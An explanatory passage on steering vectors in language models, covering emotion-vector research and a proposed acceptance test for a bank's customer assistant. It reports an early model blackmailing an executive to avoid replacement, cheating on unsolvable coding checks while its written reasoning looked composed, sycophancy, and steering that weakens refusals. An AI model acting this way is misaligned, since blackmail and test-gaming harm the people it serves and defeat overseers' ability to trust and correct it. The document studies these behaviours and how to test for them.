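Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the average activation over its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. To reduce unrelated differences, they also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

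They then steered the model in a test in which it plays an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learns from the company's e-mails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5 percent as long as a typical activation. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

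| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added at 0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted at 0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" added at 0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted at 0.05 | 66% |

Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), explains that this test used an early, unreleased version of the model and that the released version rarely behaves this way. The rates show that a small push along an emotional direction can change what a model does, but they don't apply to the released version.

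Increasing a vector's strength did not always increase its effect. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added the "angry" vector at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. Subtracting "calm" at a strength of 0.1 often had the same result. A test that counted only blackmail would have recorded the decline as an improvement. Whether an emotion was pleasant did not by itself determine its effect, since "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail.

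In another test, the model had to write programs that passed a set of checks, but no honest solution could pass them all. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only on the examples in the checks. As the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. Increasing the "calm" vector over the same range reduced cheating from about 65 to about 10 percent.

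Subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating and also produced outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating about as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so readers who rated only the tone of those replies would have missed the cheating.

Adding the "calm" vector reduced both blackmail and cheating, but it may not be a safe choice for a customer assistant, because adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that this was coincidence and offered a way to test the belief. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it told the user that their art connected past, present and future. Subtracting these vectors reduced sycophancy but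 made the model harsher.

Emotion vectors also changed which tasks the model preferred. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read some of the descriptions. Adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess. With a gain of that size, the model would choose an activity about 77 percent of the time over an alternative it had previously rated equally.

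These results seem to conflict with those for risk-taking, where vectors from trait descriptions left behaviour unchanged. The models, vectors and tasks were all different. In the blackmail test, the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so a frantic tone could influence the decision, whereas in the games the model only had to give a number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the "desperate" vector also led to cheating when the reasoning looked calm. Formality may affect conduct less than desperation does, but this needs testing.

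### Refusals

Several studies have found that steering with a vector made for an unrelated purpose can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A likely reason is that the vector partly overlaps with directions that control refusal.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, repair much of this damage by subtracting the part of the steering vector that lies along a direction r. Xu removed the word "Imagine" from an analogy vector in the same way, but here the operator does not have to know the direction in advance. They train r so that removing it restores as many refusals of harmful requests as possible, while keeping the vector's intended effect and not making the model refuse more harmless requests.

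In three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the repaired vectors restored refusals to about the level of the unsteered model or better. On average, they had 105 percent of the intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in the larger Qwen. Removing a standard refusal direction taken from earlier research requires no training, but it helped much less.

Both conditions were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them in one experiment with Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. That vector would still have scored very well on a safety test with only harmful requests.

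The main experiments used vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction, so they provide little evidence about tone. An appendix adds conciseness, the only target close to a style. It is uncertain how often a warmth or formality vector weakens refusals, or how well the repair would preserve a subtle tone. The damage also depended on the model and on whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector, so an operator who uses a slider to set the vector's strength should test refusals at both ends.

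### An acceptance test

A vector that passes a test of tone can still fail in other ways, so the acceptance test must also cover behaviour. With all settings fixed, the operator runs every prompt with and without steering and does not tell the raters which replies were steered.

| Area | Prompts | What to compare with the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| Style | New questions from the service, including angry and distressed customers | Tone ratings from about ten people and from a judge not used for tuning |
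| Coherence | The same questions, plus some long conversations | The worst replies, length and repeated phrases |
| Facts | Questions with known answers, some with a false belief or a sad remark | Share of wrong answers |
| Refusals | Requests the model should decline, and harmless ones that resemble them | Wrongly answered and wrongly declined requests |
| Real tasks | Complete cases, including some the assistant can't resolve | Correct decisions, missing details and false promises |

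The unsolvable cases follow from the experiments with desperation. A bank of test cases could include a customer who pleads for a refund that the assistant has no authority to grant. The assistant should explain this kindly, and it fails the test if it promises the money or invents a rule. If the assistant can take actions, such as approving payments, the test should record the actions it takes rather than its description of how it would act.

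*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering consistently tended to make models perform worse, often by a large margin, and that many studies don't measure this properly. It recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and checking how well they predict high-quality text. Both tests are cheap enough to run on every candidate vector before the bank pays for human ratings.

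Comparing replies to the same prompt makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the bank asks 300 factual questions and gets these invented results:

| | Steered model right | Steered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model right | 240 | 18 |
| Unsteered model wrong | 6 | 36 |

The unsteered model gets 42 questions wrong, or 14 percent, and the steered model gets 54 wrong, or 18 percent. Only the 24 questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help measure the change. The steered model gets 18 of these wrong, and the unsteered model gets 6 wrong. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so the vector has probably made the assistant less accurate. If the bank had given each model a different set of 300 questions and got the same error rates, the four-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

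For serious failures, such as a false promise of money, the bank may want to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If it calculates a separate limit for each of the five areas at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 25 percent. Using 99 percent confidence for each keeps that chance to 5 percent at most. At that confidence level, 300 prompts with no failures give an upper limit of about 1.5 percent, and a limit of 1 percent requires 459 prompts with no failures.

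The bank also has to decide how much change from the unsteered model it will accept. Steering is meant to change the replies, and a warmer reply may reasonably be a little longer, but a warmer tone does not justify a drop in accuracy. Writing down the limits before the test makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards.

### Limits that prompting and fine-tuning share

Most of these limits also apply to prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt or a fine-tuned model needs the same acceptance test, and the calculation for 300 test prompts is the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so a change of tone can affect behaviour whichever method produces it.

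The methods differ more in what they guarantee by construction. A user's text can't remove fine-tuning or a steering vector, but a system prompt applies only while it remains in the context.

Prompts are easier to inspect than style vectors because people can read them. A colleague who reviews "be formal, but never cold" can see what the operator asked for, but would learn nothing from looking at a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model may still respond to the prompt in unexpected ways. Developers can also read the training examples used for fine-tuning, but they can easily miss a habit that runs through thousands of replies.

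The gap between self-description and behaviour also appears with prompting, where Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar ordering of their methods. Fine-tuning may link the two more closely. They cite earlier work in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. They suggest judging a training method by whether it builds that link into the model's internal representations, since a model's statements and actions can agree without sharing a cause.
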